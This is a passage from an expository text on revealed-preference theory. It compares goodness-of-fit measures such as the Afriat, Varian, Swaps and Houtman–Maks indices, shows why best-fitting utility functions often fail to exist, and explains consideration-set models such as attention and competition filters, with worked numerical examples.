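The first two penalties work because the cheapest bundle that U ranks above the purchase determines how far the budget has to shrink. The permissive model gives the same losses, so a low Afriat index is not evidence that the consumer examined all the cheap bundles. Similarly, a purchase that Houtman–Maks discards need not come from a one-bundle set.

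The measures therefore penalise the same overlooked region differently. If the region is large but its bundles all cost nearly as much as the purchase, the Afriat penalty is small and the Swaps penalty is large. The reverse is true if the region is small but includes very cheap bundles.

Apesteguia and Ballester use a similar contrast to argue for Swaps. In their example, a person's choices fit one ranking of k options perfectly, except for a rare mistake when choosing from the full menu. Choosing the worst option seems much worse than choosing the second best, and its Swaps index is k − 1 times as high. Houtman–Maks gives the two mistakes the same score. Varian's index does too if the best option is also the cheapest, because in both cases the budget has to shrink until the person can no longer afford the best option. Afriat's index can even treat choosing the worst option as the smaller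 departure from rationality.

For a study of attention, I expect the number of better options a person missed to matter more than those options' prices, which favours Swaps. But volume is a rough substitute for that number, because it counts a thousand nearly identical bundles as a thousand separate oversights, while a shopper may think of them as one option.

Apesteguia and Ballester also show that minimising swaps recovers the person's true ranking under a wide range of models of random mistakes. Lu and Netzer extend this result to budget sets, but only under a monotonicity condition that some models of interest violate.

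### Which losses are penalties on consideration sets

Chen and colleagues do not give a general test for whether a loss function can arise in this way, but one follows from their definitions. For a utility function U, let Lₜ(U) be the set of affordable bundles on occasion t that U ranks no higher than the purchase, and let L(U) be the list of these sets. A loss function is a penalty on consideration sets exactly when it meets the following condition:

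If L(U) is richer than L(V), then Q(U; D) ≤ Q(V; D).

In particular, two functions with the same list must have the same loss.

Every loss that comes from a penalty meets the condition. A list of consideration sets works with U exactly when each of its sets lies inside Lₜ(U). If L(U) is richer than L(V), every list that works with V also works with U, so the lowest penalty for U cannot be higher than for V.

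Conversely, suppose a loss Q meets the condition. The analyst can allow the list L(U) for each utility function U, with penalty Q(U; D), plus the list of full budget sets, with penalty zero. The condition guarantees that shrinking the sets never lowers the penalty. L(U) then has the lowest penalty of all the lists that work with U, so the loss for U is Q(U; D). This proves only that some penalty exists, and that penalty may be a poor measure of inattention.

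Nonlinear least squares, another common measure, fails the test. For a given U, it finds the best bundles in the same budget sets and adds up their squared distances from the actual purchases. To see the problem, compare x + 2y with a function V that equals x + 2y up to a score of 12 and then rises differently:

V(x, y) = 12 + (x + 2y − 12)(1 + x/2) when x + 2y > 12.

Both functions explain the purchase of B on day 2, and both rank the same affordable bundles above A on day 1, so any penalty on consideration sets must give them the same loss. But the best affordable bundle on day 1 is (0, 12) for x + 2y and (1, 10) for V. Their squared distances from A are 125 and 80, so V has the lower least-squares loss. Least squares depends on where the best bundle lies, as well as on which bundles are better than the purchase.

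Least squares also suits a different kind of error, in which a consumer aims for the best bundle and misses, or an observer records the quantities inaccurately. In 1985 Varian proposed looking for the nearest consistent data, but by 1990 he preferred to measure fit in money, noting that a purchase can be far from the predicted bundle and still give almost the same utility.

A measure can pass the test even if its definition is not stated in terms of sets. In *Consumer Theory with Misperceived Tastes*, de Clippel and Rozen (2018) study consumers who misjudge their *marginal rate of substitution*, the amount of one good they would give up for a little more of another. A consumer who maximises a smooth utility function and buys some of every good chooses a bundle where this rate equals the price ratio. De Clippel and Rozen measure the largest percentage gap between the rate and the price ratio.

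When there is a gap, the affordable bundles next to the purchase that are better than it form a wedge, which narrows as the gap closes. A function that ranks fewer affordable bundles above the purchase can't have a wider wedge, so its loss is no higher. This fits one of de Clippel and Rozen's interpretations, in which the consumer compares the purchase only with nearby bundles.

Moving from A to B means the shopper gives up 2 units of the first good for 2.5 of the second, a rate of 1.25. If B is better than A, the shopper's rate at A must be below 1.25, so the gap from the day-1 price ratio of 2 is at least 37.5%. If A is better than B, the gap on day 2 is at least 60%. The index is the smaller of the two, 0.375, which is three times Afriat's. De Clippel and Rozen prove that their index is never lower than Afriat's, although the two can be equal.

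### What Afriat's number means

Afriat's index is by far the most widely used of these measures, and most researchers interpret it as wasted money. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes a 5% shortfall as if the consumer had thrown away 5% of the budget. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives the matching formula. Each utility function is assigned the largest share of spending that the consumer could have saved on any one occasion without losing utility, and the index is the smallest of these values across all utility functions.

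If B is at least as good as A for the shopper, the shopper could have bought B on day 1 and saved 1.5. If A is at least as good as B, buying A on day 2 would have saved 3. So whatever well-behaved utility function the shopper has, the shopper wasted at least 12.5% of one day's budget. The waste could be much larger, such as 62.5% if the utility is x + 2y. These percentages are shares of a single day's budget, and 1.5 is only 6.25% of the 24 that the shopper spent over both days.

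*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), a note by Federico Echenique, calls the wasted-income interpretation questionable. Echenique also shows that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still appear more rational on this index. He therefore doubts that researchers should use it to rank people by rationality or to measure how much their rationality differs.

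Suppose a second shopper faces the same prices, cares almost entirely about good 2 on day 1 and good 1 on day 2, and buys (0, 12) and then (12, 0). This shopper's tastes change almost completely, but the purchases satisfy GARP and the Afriat index is zero. The favourite good was the cheaper one each day, so the stable utility function x + y explains both purchases. The first shopper spent five-sixths of the budget on good 1 on day 1 and a quarter on day 2. A smaller change in tastes could explain those purchases, even though their index is higher, at 0.125.

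Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index and see no difficulty in interpreting it. They prove that a well-behaved utility function e-rationalises the purchases exactly when, on every occasion, reaching the same utility would have cost at least a share e of what the consumer spent. This is a natural standard for supermarket data, which cover only some of what a household buys, because money saved on groceries can pay for something else. In a laboratory, where subjects often can't keep what they don't spend, the index describes how much the experimenter could have cut the budget in some round without making the subject worse off.

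The index does not count the money a consumer could have saved by timing purchases differently. In one of Polisson and Quah's examples, a consumer buys the bundle (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and the bundle (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), spending 10 in total. Buying the larger bundle when prices were low would have cut the total to 8, but the consumer still gets a perfect score. Polisson and Quah think this is right, since people may want more food during a festival even if prices are higher.

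I think Polisson and Quah establish what the index means for a consumer with a fixed utility function. But that doesn't answer Echenique's objection to ranking people by it. The index measures the cost of an inconsistency at the prices someone happened to face, so it can miss a large change in tastes. Comparisons between people are safer when everyone faces the same budgets, but the example of the two shoppers shows that even then a lower index need not mean steadier tastes.

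Changing tastes can also account for a positive index. In *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, Banzhaf (2026) shows that, for choices between separate alternatives, adjustments for cost inefficiency are equivalent to the random errors in a standard random-utility model. The data therefore can't distinguish a person with fixed tastes who makes mistakes from one who makes no mistakes but whose tastes change temporarily. This ambiguity didn't arise for most choices in his survey data on improvements to ecosystems in the southern Appalachians, because 97% of the observations needed no adjustment.

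Another interpretation is that the shopper saw the better bundle but couldn't tell it was better. Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, models a shopper with a stable true ranking who notices only sufficiently large differences. The shopper's threshold is a number λ above 1, such that multiplying every quantity in a bundle by λ or more always makes a noticeable improvement. Dziewulski proves that the lowest threshold that can explain the purchases is 1/e, where e is Afriat's efficiency score.

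For the shopper, 1/0.875 is about 1.14. Suppose the threshold were only 1.1. On day 1 the shopper could afford a bundle 10% larger than B, which would be noticeably better than B, but bought A. The larger bundle was therefore not noticeably better than A, so A is truly better than B. The same argument on day 2 shows that B is truly better than A, which is a contradiction. With a threshold above 12/10.5, or about 1.14, the shopper could not afford the enlarged B on day 1, so the argument fails.

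Dziewulski applied this to an experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about risky assets. About 80% violated GARP. With one threshold for all 25 choices, the median subject noticed only differences of at least 7.5%. When the threshold could vary between choices, the median subject's average threshold was only 0.5%. This suggests that a few bad choices account for much of the typical Afriat score.

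However, the thresholds are hard to take literally. A bundle that is 14% larger contains more of everything, and most people would see that if the two bundles were side by side. The model more plausibly describes people who have only a vague sense of how much they value different bundles.

All of these interpretations fit the same purchases and give the same number. To separate them, a researcher would need other evidence, such as what the shopper chooses when shown B on day 1. A shopper who preferred B but had overlooked it would switch, while one who couldn't tell the bundles apart, or who preferred A that day, would have no reason to.

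## Why a best-fitting utility function often does not exist

When a shopper's purchases violate GARP, there is usually no well-behaved utility function with the lowest loss. An analyst who has chosen a penalty therefore usually can't estimate the shopper's preferences by finding the function that fits best. The shopper's Afriat index is 0.125, and some functions have losses of 0.13, 0.126 or 0.1251, but none has a loss of exactly 0.125.

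### A share that the analyst can approach but not reach

A loss of 0.125 would mean that some function U explains both purchases when the shopper considers only the bundle bought and bundles costing at most 0.875 of the budget, or 10.5. On day 1, B costs exactly 10.5, so U(A) ≥ U(B). On day 2, the bundle (6, 2) costs 10 and has more of the first good than A, so U(B) ≥ U(6, 2) > U(A). These conditions contradict each other, so no function has a loss of 0.125.

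If the share is even slightly lower, the shopper no longer considers B on day 1 and the contradiction disappears. For any small positive number d, take the function

U(x, y) = min( (3/d)(2x + y − 10.5 + d), x + 2y − 9 ).

The function gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 3. On day 1, any bundle that costs 10.5 − d or less makes the first term zero or negative, so it can't score higher than A. On day 2, no affordable bundle makes the second term larger than 3, so none scores higher than B. The loss is 0.125 + d/12, which is 0.135 when d is 0.12 and 0.126 when d is 0.012. Setting d to zero would mean dividing by zero. As d shrinks, the function rises more steeply near the line 2x + y = 10.5, and in the limit it would have to jump there, which a well-behaved function can't do because it is continuous.

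Functions fitted to the same purchases can have almost the same loss but rank other bundles differently. If an analyst settles for a loss of 0.126, the ranking can therefore depend on where the analyst stopped. When d is 0.12, the bundle (3, 4.4) scores 0.5 and (5.3, 0) scores −3.7. When d is 0.012, (3, 4.4) scores −22 and (5.3, 0) still scores −3.7, so the ranking reverses.

### Accuracy, continuity and minimisability

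*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* traces the problem to a conflict between three properties:

- **Accuracy.** An index is accurate for a class of utility functions if it is zero exactly when some function in the class explains the purchases under full consideration. An accurate loss function, as before, is zero exactly when U itself explains them.
- **Continuity.** An index is continuous if, for any fixed number of purchases, tiny changes in prices and quantities never change it abruptly.
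- **Minimisability.** A loss function is minimisable for a class if, for every data set, some function in the class has the lowest loss.

An inaccurate index sometimes gives a perfect score to someone whose purchases violate GARP. With a discontinuous index, a small error in recording someone's purchases can change their score greatly.

For well-behaved utility functions, no index is both accurate and continuous. The paper's proof uses a consumer who buys (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), and who at prices (2, 1) buys

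qₙ = (4 − 1/(3n), 4 + 2/(3n)), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

As n grows, qₙ moves along its budget line towards (4, 4).

| | Cost at prices (2, 1) | Cost at prices (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| qₙ | 12 | 12 + 1/n |
| (4, 4) | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 5) | 9 | 12 |

The consumer could have bought (2, 5) for 9 when buying qₙ for 12, so qₙ P (2, 5). But qₙ was slightly too expensive when the consumer bought (2, 5), so that purchase does not reveal a preference for (2, 5) over qₙ. The data therefore satisfy GARP for every n, and an accurate index must be zero.

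If we replace qₙ with (4, 4), the consumer could just afford this bundle on the second occasion, when it costs exactly 12. Then (4, 4) P (2, 5) and (2, 5) R (4, 4), which violates GARP, so an accurate index must be positive. But the index was zero along the whole sequence, so a continuous index must also be zero at (4, 4). Therefore no index can be both accurate and continuous.

Requiring continuity only in quantities doesn't help, because the prices never change in this example. Permitting only strictly concave utility functions doesn't help either, because they can explain the purchases for every n but not at the limit. The proof also works with more than two goods if the consumer buys none of the additional goods.

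No loss function for well-behaved utility functions can be accurate, be minimisable and produce a continuous index. Suppose a loss function is accurate and minimisable. If the purchases violate GARP, every well-behaved utility function has a positive loss. Because the loss function is minimisable, one of those losses is the lowest, so the index is positive. The index is therefore accurate, and an accurate index can't be continuous.

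This covers every loss that comes from a penalty on consideration sets. For example, if the penalty is total overlooked area, the loss is accurate and the index is continuous, so a best-fitting function can't always exist.

### How the common measures fail

| Measure | Is the index accurate? | Is the index continuous? | Is there a best-fitting function when GARP fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | No | Yes | Almost never |
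| Varian | No | Yes | Never |
| Swaps | No | Yes | Never |
| Least squares | No | Yes | Never |
| Houtman–Maks | Yes | No | Always |

Earlier papers cited in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* had separately noted that the Afriat and Varian indices are inaccurate and that the Houtman–Maks index jumps. The impossibility result shows that no index can avoid both problems.

The result matters in practice because most real purchase records violate GARP. In the data on 267 households' drinks purchases, only 16 satisfied it. For the other 94%, no well-behaved utility function fits best under the Varian, Swaps or least-squares loss.

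The Varian and Swaps losses never have a minimiser when GARP fails. Suppose some function U had the lowest loss. It must contradict at least one revealed preference, say of q over r. If U ranks r strictly above q, by continuity it also ranks a slightly smaller, cheaper bundle than r above q. The analyst could reduce the loss by making U fall more steeply just below r, as in the functions with ever smaller d. If U instead ranks q and r equally and r was strictly cheaper, the analyst could reduce the loss by breaking the tie in favour of q. In both cases, U did not have the lowest loss.

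Breaking a tie doesn't always reduce Afriat's loss, because that loss depends only on the worst occasion. Suppose a consumer buys (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle costs 12 when bought and 9 on the other occasion. The function min(2x + y, x + 2y) gives both bundles a score of 9, and no bundle costing 9 or less on either occasion scores higher, so its Afriat loss is 0.25, the lowest possible. Breaking the tie would remove the need for a budget cut on one occasion, but the other would still require a cut of more than 25%.

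The Varian loss with summed shortfalls is 0.5 for this function because it adds the two cuts together. Functions that rank one bundle above the other have Varian losses arbitrarily close to 0.25. Even with the Afriat loss, a minimiser exists here only because two cost ratios are exactly equal. A small change in one price or quantity can make them unequal, and then no minimiser exists.

### Penalties with finitely many values

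Under Houtman–Maks, a best-fitting utility function always exists because the loss is a count of purchases. With T purchases, the loss of any utility function is a whole number between 0 and T, so some function attains the lowest loss. The same argument works for every penalty that takes only finitely many values on a given data set, since a finite set of numbers always has a smallest member.

If such a loss is also accurate, its index must be discontinuous. In the example with (4, 4), the Houtman–Maks index is 0 for every n and 1 at the limit, so an arbitrarily small change in one bundle forces the analyst to discard one of the two purchases.

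The jumps can be much smaller than that. If the analyst rounds Afriat's penalty up to the next whole percentage point, the rounded penalty still meets both conditions. The shopper's index becomes 0.13, and some functions have exactly that loss. In the example with (4, 4), the index now jumps only from 0 to 0.01.

Rounding guarantees a best-fitting function but doesn't make it unique, so an analyst may still have to choose arbitrarily among several minimisers. In the family above, every function with d of 0.06 or less has a rounded loss of 0.13, but (3, 4.4) ranks above (5.3, 0) when d is 0.06 and below it when d is 0.012. Houtman–Maks has the same problem on a larger scale, since 2x + y and x + 2y are both best-fitting but rank A and B in opposite orders.

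### How serious is the inaccuracy?

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* argues that the inaccuracy of the four continuous indices is not a serious shortcoming. It calls an index *essentially accurate* if it meets two conditions. The index must be zero whenever some function in the class explains the purchases. Whenever the index is zero, the analyst must also be able to make the purchases fit some function in the class by moving the bundles as little as she likes along their own budget lines. In the example, moving (4, 4) slightly towards more of the second good and less of the first is enough.

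The Afriat, Varian, Swaps and least-squares indices are essentially accurate for well-behaved functions. Each is zero if and only if no cycle consists entirely of strict preferences. Any violation they are zero for therefore includes at least one bundle that cost exactly the whole budget on another occasion. The shopper's cycle between A and B includes no such bundle, so all four indices are positive.

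With two purchases, it is easy to see how to remove a borderline violation. With more, a change that breaks one cycle might create another, so the proof adds purchases one at a time:

1. If no cycle is entirely strict, at least one of the bundles, say q, was never strictly cheaper than what the consumer bought on another occasion.
2. Set q aside. Assume that small changes to the remaining bundles are enough for some well-behaved function U to explain them.
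3. Find the bundle U would choose from the budget set for q, and move q a very short way towards it.
4. Any other purchase that is now revealed preferred to the moved bundle would also be revealed preferred to the bundle U would choose. A cycle through the moved bundle would therefore still be there if the consumer had bought U's choice. But U explains all the purchases in that case, so there is no cycle.

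Borderline violations can be common in experiments. Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, reviewed four studies, and in three of them the Afriat index gives a perfect score to most of the violations. This is probably because experimenters often use a few budgets with round numbers, so that budget lines cross at bundles people like to choose. A researcher who reports only the Afriat index would count subjects with these violations as fully consistent. Running the GARP test as well takes little effort and identifies them.

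Essential accuracy does not guarantee that a minimiser exists, though. The shopper's purchases are well away from the border, yet no well-behaved function fits them best under any of the four continuous measures.

### Permitting fewer utility functions

Another response is to allow fewer utility functions. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, minimise measures such as Varian's within a family of functions that differ only in a few parameters. A best-fitting member exists if the measure changes continuously with the parameters and the parameters have a closed and bounded range. If the range is unbounded, the analyst also has to check that the measure doesn't keep falling as a parameter grows.

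Suppose, for instance, that the shopper's utility must have the form wx + y, with w positive. When w is between 0.5 and 2, the cheapest way to match A on day 1 is to buy only the second good, at a cost of 5w + 2. The cheapest way to match B on day 2 is to buy only the first good, at a cost of 3 + 4.5/w. The first cost rises with w and the second falls, so the loss on the worse day is smallest when the two costs are equal. They are both about 7.27 when w is about 1.05. The Afriat loss is then about 0.394, the lowest for any value of w.

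Halevy and colleagues split a loss like this into two parts. The first is the index for the wider class, which measures how inconsistent the purchases are. The second is *misspecification*, the extra loss from restricting utility to a particular family. For the shopper, inconsistency accounts for 0.125 of the loss and the assumption of linear utility for 0.269, or about two-thirds of the total.

They report a similar contrast between two people in an earlier experiment on risky choices. They measured the loss with a version of Varian's measure and fitted a two-parameter model of *disappointment aversion*, in which people may give too much or too little weight to the better outcome. Subject 320's choices satisfied GARP, yet the best-fitting function had a loss of 13.2%, all of it from misspecification. The model fitted Subject 209 better, with a loss of only 5.6%, about half of it from misspecification,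 even though this person's choices included 114 violations of GARP.

Halevy and colleagues also tested whether their estimates predict choices. They estimated the preferences of 203 subjects from their choices on budget sets, using both Varian's measure and least squares, and then offered each subject pairs of options that the two estimates ranked differently. Estimates based on Varian's measure correctly predicted about 54% of these choices, and 62.5% among subjects whose estimated preferences were not convex. The advantage is modest, but it suggests that a minimiser within a family can be a useful estimate.

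Halevy and colleagues' definition of a consumer's "approximate preferences" is more vulnerable. It covers the utility functions whose loss equals the Varian index, from a class even wider than the well-behaved ones. They remark that there is generally more than one such function, but for the shopper there are none, by the same argument that ruled out a common share of 0.875. This doesn't affect their estimates, because they minimise the loss within the family.

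An analyst doesn't always have to restrict utility to a few parameters. A theorem in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* shows that a class of continuous utility functions has an accurate and minimisable loss with a continuous index exactly when the data sets it can explain form a *closed* set. That is, if the class can explain every data set in a convergent sequence, it can also explain the limit. The class of well-behaved functions fails this condition, as the sequence approaching (4, 4) shows.

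*Homothetic* functions satisfy it. These are functions for which multiplying every quantity in two bundles by the same number never changes their ranking. Varian showed in 1983 that a well-behaved homothetic function explains a set of purchases exactly when, around every cycle q₁, q₂, …, qₖ, q₁,

(p₁ · q₂ / p₁ · q₁) × (p₂ · q₃ / p₂ · q₂) × … × (pₖ · q₁ / pₖ · qₖ) ≥ 1.

This is a weak inequality between continuous quantities, so if it holds at every point in a sequence, it also holds at the limit. In the example with (4, 4), the product is 0.75 × (1 + 1/(12n)), which is below 1 for every n. No homothetic function could therefore explain the purchases even before the limit, so an accurate index does not have to jump at the limit.

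For the shopper, the product is 0.875 × 0.75, or about 0.656. If a homothetic function explains the purchases with a common share e, then A must be at least as good as B scaled by e/0.875, and B at least as good as A scaled by e/0.75. Together these imply that A is at least as good as A scaled by e²/0.656, so e can't exceed 0.81. The function min(2x + y, 1.08(x + 2y)) reaches this share, up to rounding. Its Afriat loss of 0.19 is the lowest of any homothetic function, so here a minimiser exists even for a loss based on consideration sets.

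The general proof defines loss as the distance from the actual data to the nearest data set that U explains, rather than as a penalty on consideration sets. It therefore doesn't show that every such penalty has a minimiser in a closed class.

Expected utility with a concave utility function for money also gives a closed class, whether or not the analyst knows the probabilities the person has in mind. The goods here are payouts in different states of the world. A person with such preferences chooses a larger payout in one state than in another only if the first state's price, divided by its probability, is no higher than the second's. The full test extends this comparison across occasions and again uses only weak inequalities.

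These restrictions need justification beyond convenience. Homothetic preferences imply that, at given prices, someone who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything, which poorly describes how most people buy food. If the restriction is wrong, the analyst still gets a minimiser, but its rankings may reflect the restriction more than the purchases.

### Robust preference

An analyst can still rank bundles without a best-fitting function, using a criterion from *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*. A bundle q is *robustly preferred* to r if there is a benchmark function V in the permitted class such that

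U(q) ≥ U(r) for every permitted U with Q(U; D) ≤ Q(V; D).

Robust preference for q over r means that, once the standard of fit is high enough, every function that meets it ranks q at least as high as r. The benchmark function that sets this standard only has to fit well enough to exclude functions that rank r above q, so the definition works even if better-fitting functions always exist. If best-fitting functions exist, any of them can serve as the benchmark, and q is robustly preferred to r exactly when all of them rank q at least as high as r.

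In the example with (4, 4), any well-behaved function that ranks (2, 5) at least as high as (4, 4) has an Afriat loss of at least 0.25, because (2, 5) cost only 9 when the consumer spent 12. Some other functions have losses arbitrarily close to zero. If the benchmark's loss is below 0.25, all the remaining functions rank (4, 4) above (2, 5), so (4, 4) is robustly preferred to (2, 5).

The relation is also transitive. If q is robustly preferred to r with one benchmark, and r to s with another, the analyst can use whichever benchmark fits better. Every function that fits at least that well agrees with both rankings, so it ranks q at least as high as s. But the relation may leave pairs unranked. For the shopper, neither (3, 4.4) nor (5.3, 0) is robustly preferred to the other under Afriat's loss, because their ranking keeps depending on how steeply the function falls.

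Checking the definition directly would involve infinitely many utility functions. For Afriat's loss and well-behaved functions, a theorem in the same paper reduces the check to a finite procedure. The notation q Pₑ r means that r cost strictly less than the share e of what the consumer spent on q, and q Rₑ r means that r cost at most that share.

1. For every pair of purchases, divide the cost of one bundle by the amount spent on the occasion of the other. Keep the ratios that are no greater than 1. With T purchases, there are at most T² of them.
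2. Start with the largest ratio and work down until no cycle consists entirely of Pₑ links. Call this ratio e*. The Afriat index is 1 − e*.
3. Check whether the purchases satisfy GARP with the share e*, so that no chain of Rₑ links at that share ends with a Pₑ link back to its start. If they do, keep all the Rₑ links. If they don't, keep only the Pₑ links.
4. Add a link from each bundle to every bundle that has no more of any good.
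5. Take the *transitive closure*, which means adding a link from q to r whenever a chain of links leads from q to r. The links are then exactly the robust preferences.

Step 2 needs to check only strict cycles. Any other cycle includes a bundle whose cost is exactly the share e, so it disappears as soon as the share falls slightly and doesn't change how high a share the analyst can approach. Step 3 follows from the same fact, because if GARP fails at e*, every well-behaved function has a share below e*. Links that hold only at exactly e* therefore give no information, but strict links still hold when the share is slightly lower.

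For the shopper, e* is 0.875 and GARP fails at that share, so the analyst keeps only the strict link from B to A. For the consumer who bought (5, 2) and (2, 5), e* is 0.75 and GARP holds at that share, so the analyst keeps the links in both directions, and each bundle is robustly preferred to the other.

The inferred preference can depend on the loss function. Afriat's loss implies that the consumer is indifferent between (5, 2) and (2, 5). With Varian's summed shortfalls, functions that rank (5, 2) higher and functions that rank (2, 5) higher both come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss. No benchmark excludes either group, so neither bundle is robustly preferred and their ranking is undetermined.

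In step 5, links can connect bundles that the consumer never bought. In the example with (4, 4), that bundle is robustly preferred to (2, 5). The bundle (4.5, 4) has more of the first good than (4, 4), and (2, 5) has more of the second good than (2, 4.5). So (4.5, 4) is robustly preferred to (2, 4.5), although the consumer bought neither bundle and neither has at least as much of both goods as the other.

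The computation is manageable for ordinary data. A household with 44 recorded purchases has at most 1,936 ratios, and a standard algorithm finds the cycles and computes the closure. The online appendix to *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* gives comparable methods for the Varian and Houtman–Maks losses, but Polisson and Quah note that those two indices take much more computation, especially when the analyst permits only a narrower class of functions. Halevy and colleagues had this difficulty with Varian's index in the experiment that included subjects 209 and 320. Of the 35 subjects who violated GARP, they could compute the index exactly for 22 and very closely for another four, and they excluded the other nine from the analysis.

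## Restricting how consideration sets form

The penalty method favours explanations in which a person overlooks little, so it can go wrong for people who overlook a lot. Masatlioglu and colleagues instead assume a rule for how attention responds when the menu changes, and infer only the preferences that the choices imply under that rule, however many options the person must have missed. In their view, an analyst has to assume something about attention. The standard theory, for example, assumes that people consider every option.

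### Attention filters

The setting is simpler than a market with prices. A person picks one option from each of several finite menus and is never indifferent between two options. If C(S) is the consideration set when the menu is S, then C is an *attention filter* when

C(S) = C(S without y) whenever y is not in C(S).

Withdrawing an option the person had overlooked therefore makes no difference to what they consider. Someone who has never heard of a certain laptop, and doesn't suspect they have missed anything, won't notice when shops stop selling it. The condition also makes sense for people who deliberately choose which options to inspect. Suppose someone with four options inspects two and ignores the others because inspecting them isn't worth the effort. If one of the ignored options disappears, the person has no reason to start inspecting the other, since they could have done so before.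 The argument fails if the menu itself conveys information, since a diner who hears that the fish is unavailable may start to wonder about the mussels.

Many everyday shortcuts are attention filters. People might compare only the three cheapest suppliers. A car buyer might look at just the cheapest car, the safest and the most fuel-efficient. A cyclist might visit only the shop with the largest range of bikes.

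To see how the rule reveals preferences, consider two people who eat at the same canteen, where the menu changes from day to day.

| Menu | Mara's choice | Theo's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta, curry, soup | Pasta | Soup |
| Pasta, curry | Pasta | Pasta |
| Curry, soup | Curry | Curry |
| Pasta, soup | Soup | Pasta |

Mara picks pasta from the full menu but switches to soup when the canteen runs out of curry. If she had overlooked the curry, its absence would not have changed her consideration set, so she would still have picked pasta. She must therefore have considered the curry and preferred the pasta.

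Her choices don't determine where soup ranks. She may like soup best but have overlooked it on the full menu and when curry was the only alternative. Or she may like it least but have overlooked pasta when only pasta and soup were available. Both explanations satisfy the rule, and in both she prefers pasta to curry.

Theo picks soup from the full menu of soup, pasta and curry. He switches to curry if there is no pasta, and to pasta if there is no curry. So he considered all three dishes on the full menu and likes soup best. He must therefore have overlooked the soup when he chose curry or pasta instead. This could happen if the canteen lists soup on a separate board, which Theo checks only when he can't decide between pasta and curry.

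In general, write x P y if the person picks x from some menu but picks something else when y is removed. The analyst can then conclude that x ranks above y, and can chain such conclusions together. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that no other conclusions about preferences follow. They also prove that an attention filter and a stable ranking can explain choices from every possible menu if and only if P contains no cycles.

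The condition is necessary because a cycle in P would put an option above itself. To see why it is also sufficient, take any ranking that agrees with P, and suppose the person considers only the chosen option and everything ranked below it in each menu. The choice is then the best option considered. Any overlooked option y ranks above the choice x, so x P y can't hold, and removing y leaves the choice unchanged. The consideration set therefore stays the same, as the rule requires.

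Knowing what people overlooked can be as useful as knowing what they like. A firm whose product sells poorly needs to know whether customers dislike it or haven't noticed it. If a customer's other choices show that they prefer the firm's product to the one they bought, they can't have considered the firm's product.

### When the least oversight points the other way

Assuming as little oversight as possible can change which option Theo appears to prefer. Suppose an analyst sees him choose twice from each pair and once from the full menu. The Swaps index scores each ranking by counting the better options he passed over, and selects the ranking with the lowest score. If he ranks pasta first, curry second and soup last, all six choices from pairs fit the ranking. The score is 2, because he passed over pasta and curry when he chose soup from the full menu. Any ranking with soup first scores at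 least 4, because he passed over soup four times in the pairs. Swaps therefore puts soup last, while the attention filter puts it first.

The two methods disagree because they treat a single unusual choice differently. The attention filter assumes every choice is free of error, so one lunch from the full menu determines Theo's favourite dish. If he picked up the soup by mistake that day, the inference is worthless. Swaps allows for such mistakes, but it treats Theo's repeated failure to notice the soup as evidence that he doesn't like it. An analyst who knows about the separate board should trust the attention filter. For an analyst who doesn't, one choice against six is weak evidence that Theo prefers the soup.

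The two methods can be combined. The consideration sets in the proof above contain the choice and everything worse, so they are the largest sets that fit a given ranking. With choices from every menu, these sets form an attention filter whenever the ranking agrees with P. Using the attention filter as the model in the penalty method therefore leaves the loss unchanged for rankings that agree with P and makes it infinite for all others. For Theo, only the rankings with soup at the top remain, and the one with the lowest score is soup, pasta, curry. When a policymaker needs a complete ranking, Masatlioglu and colleagues recommend first finding what the attention filter implies and then minimising inconsistency among the remaining rankings.

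### Competition filters

Lleras, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay proposed a different rule in 2017. Under a *competition filter*, a person who considers an option on a large menu also considers it on any smaller menu that includes it. The idea is that products compete for attention, so one that stands out on a crowded shelf will also stand out among fewer products.

This restriction changes what we can infer from a switch in choice. Theo picked soup from the full menu, so he must have considered it there. Under a competition filter, he also considered it on the smaller menus, where he chose pasta or curry instead. He therefore likes soup least, and he must have overlooked the other two dishes on the full menu.

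| Rule | Mara | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| Attention filter | Pasta above curry | Soup above pasta and curry |
| Competition filter | Soup above pasta | Pasta and curry above soup |
| Both rules together | Soup, then pasta, then curry | No ranking fits |

An analyst who knows Theo's choice from every menu, and is sure he has a stable ranking, can still conclude either that soup is his favourite or that he likes it least. The choices can't show which rule is right, because both rules explain them perfectly. For Mara, the two rules together reveal her whole ranking.

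Some shortcuts satisfy both rules. One is to consider only the three cheapest suppliers. A supplier among the three cheapest on a long list is also among the three cheapest on any shorter list that includes it. The cyclist who visits the shop with the largest range satisfies only the attention filter. If that shop sells out of several models, the cyclist may go elsewhere and no longer consider a bike that the first shop still has.

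Experiments give some evidence against the competition filter. In the *attraction effect*, people who usually choose one option over another switch when the menu gains a *decoy*, which is clearly worse than the option they switch to. The competition filter can explain this, and implies that people prefer the option they chose without the decoy. The attention filter implies only that they prefer the option they switched to over its decoy. Masatlioglu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teppan and Felfernig in which people who saw a decoy for each option chose as if there were no decoys. If one person chooses the first option with no decoys, the second when only its decoy is present, and the first again with both decoys, the competition filter leads to a contradiction but the attention filter does not. Under the competition filter, the switch between two decoys and one implies that the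 person prefers the second option, while the switch between one and none implies that they prefer the first.

### Which other models are special cases

Many models of choice that don't involve overlooking options are special cases of limited attention. One example is two-stage choice from a *shortlist*. If the criterion for eliminating options is transitive, the shortlist is an attention filter. Removing an eliminated option y from the menu can't bring anything back, because whatever eliminated y also eliminates everything y would. The person's ranking of the shortlisted options therefore also fits the attention filter. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, note that these transitive shortlists satisfy the competition filter as well.

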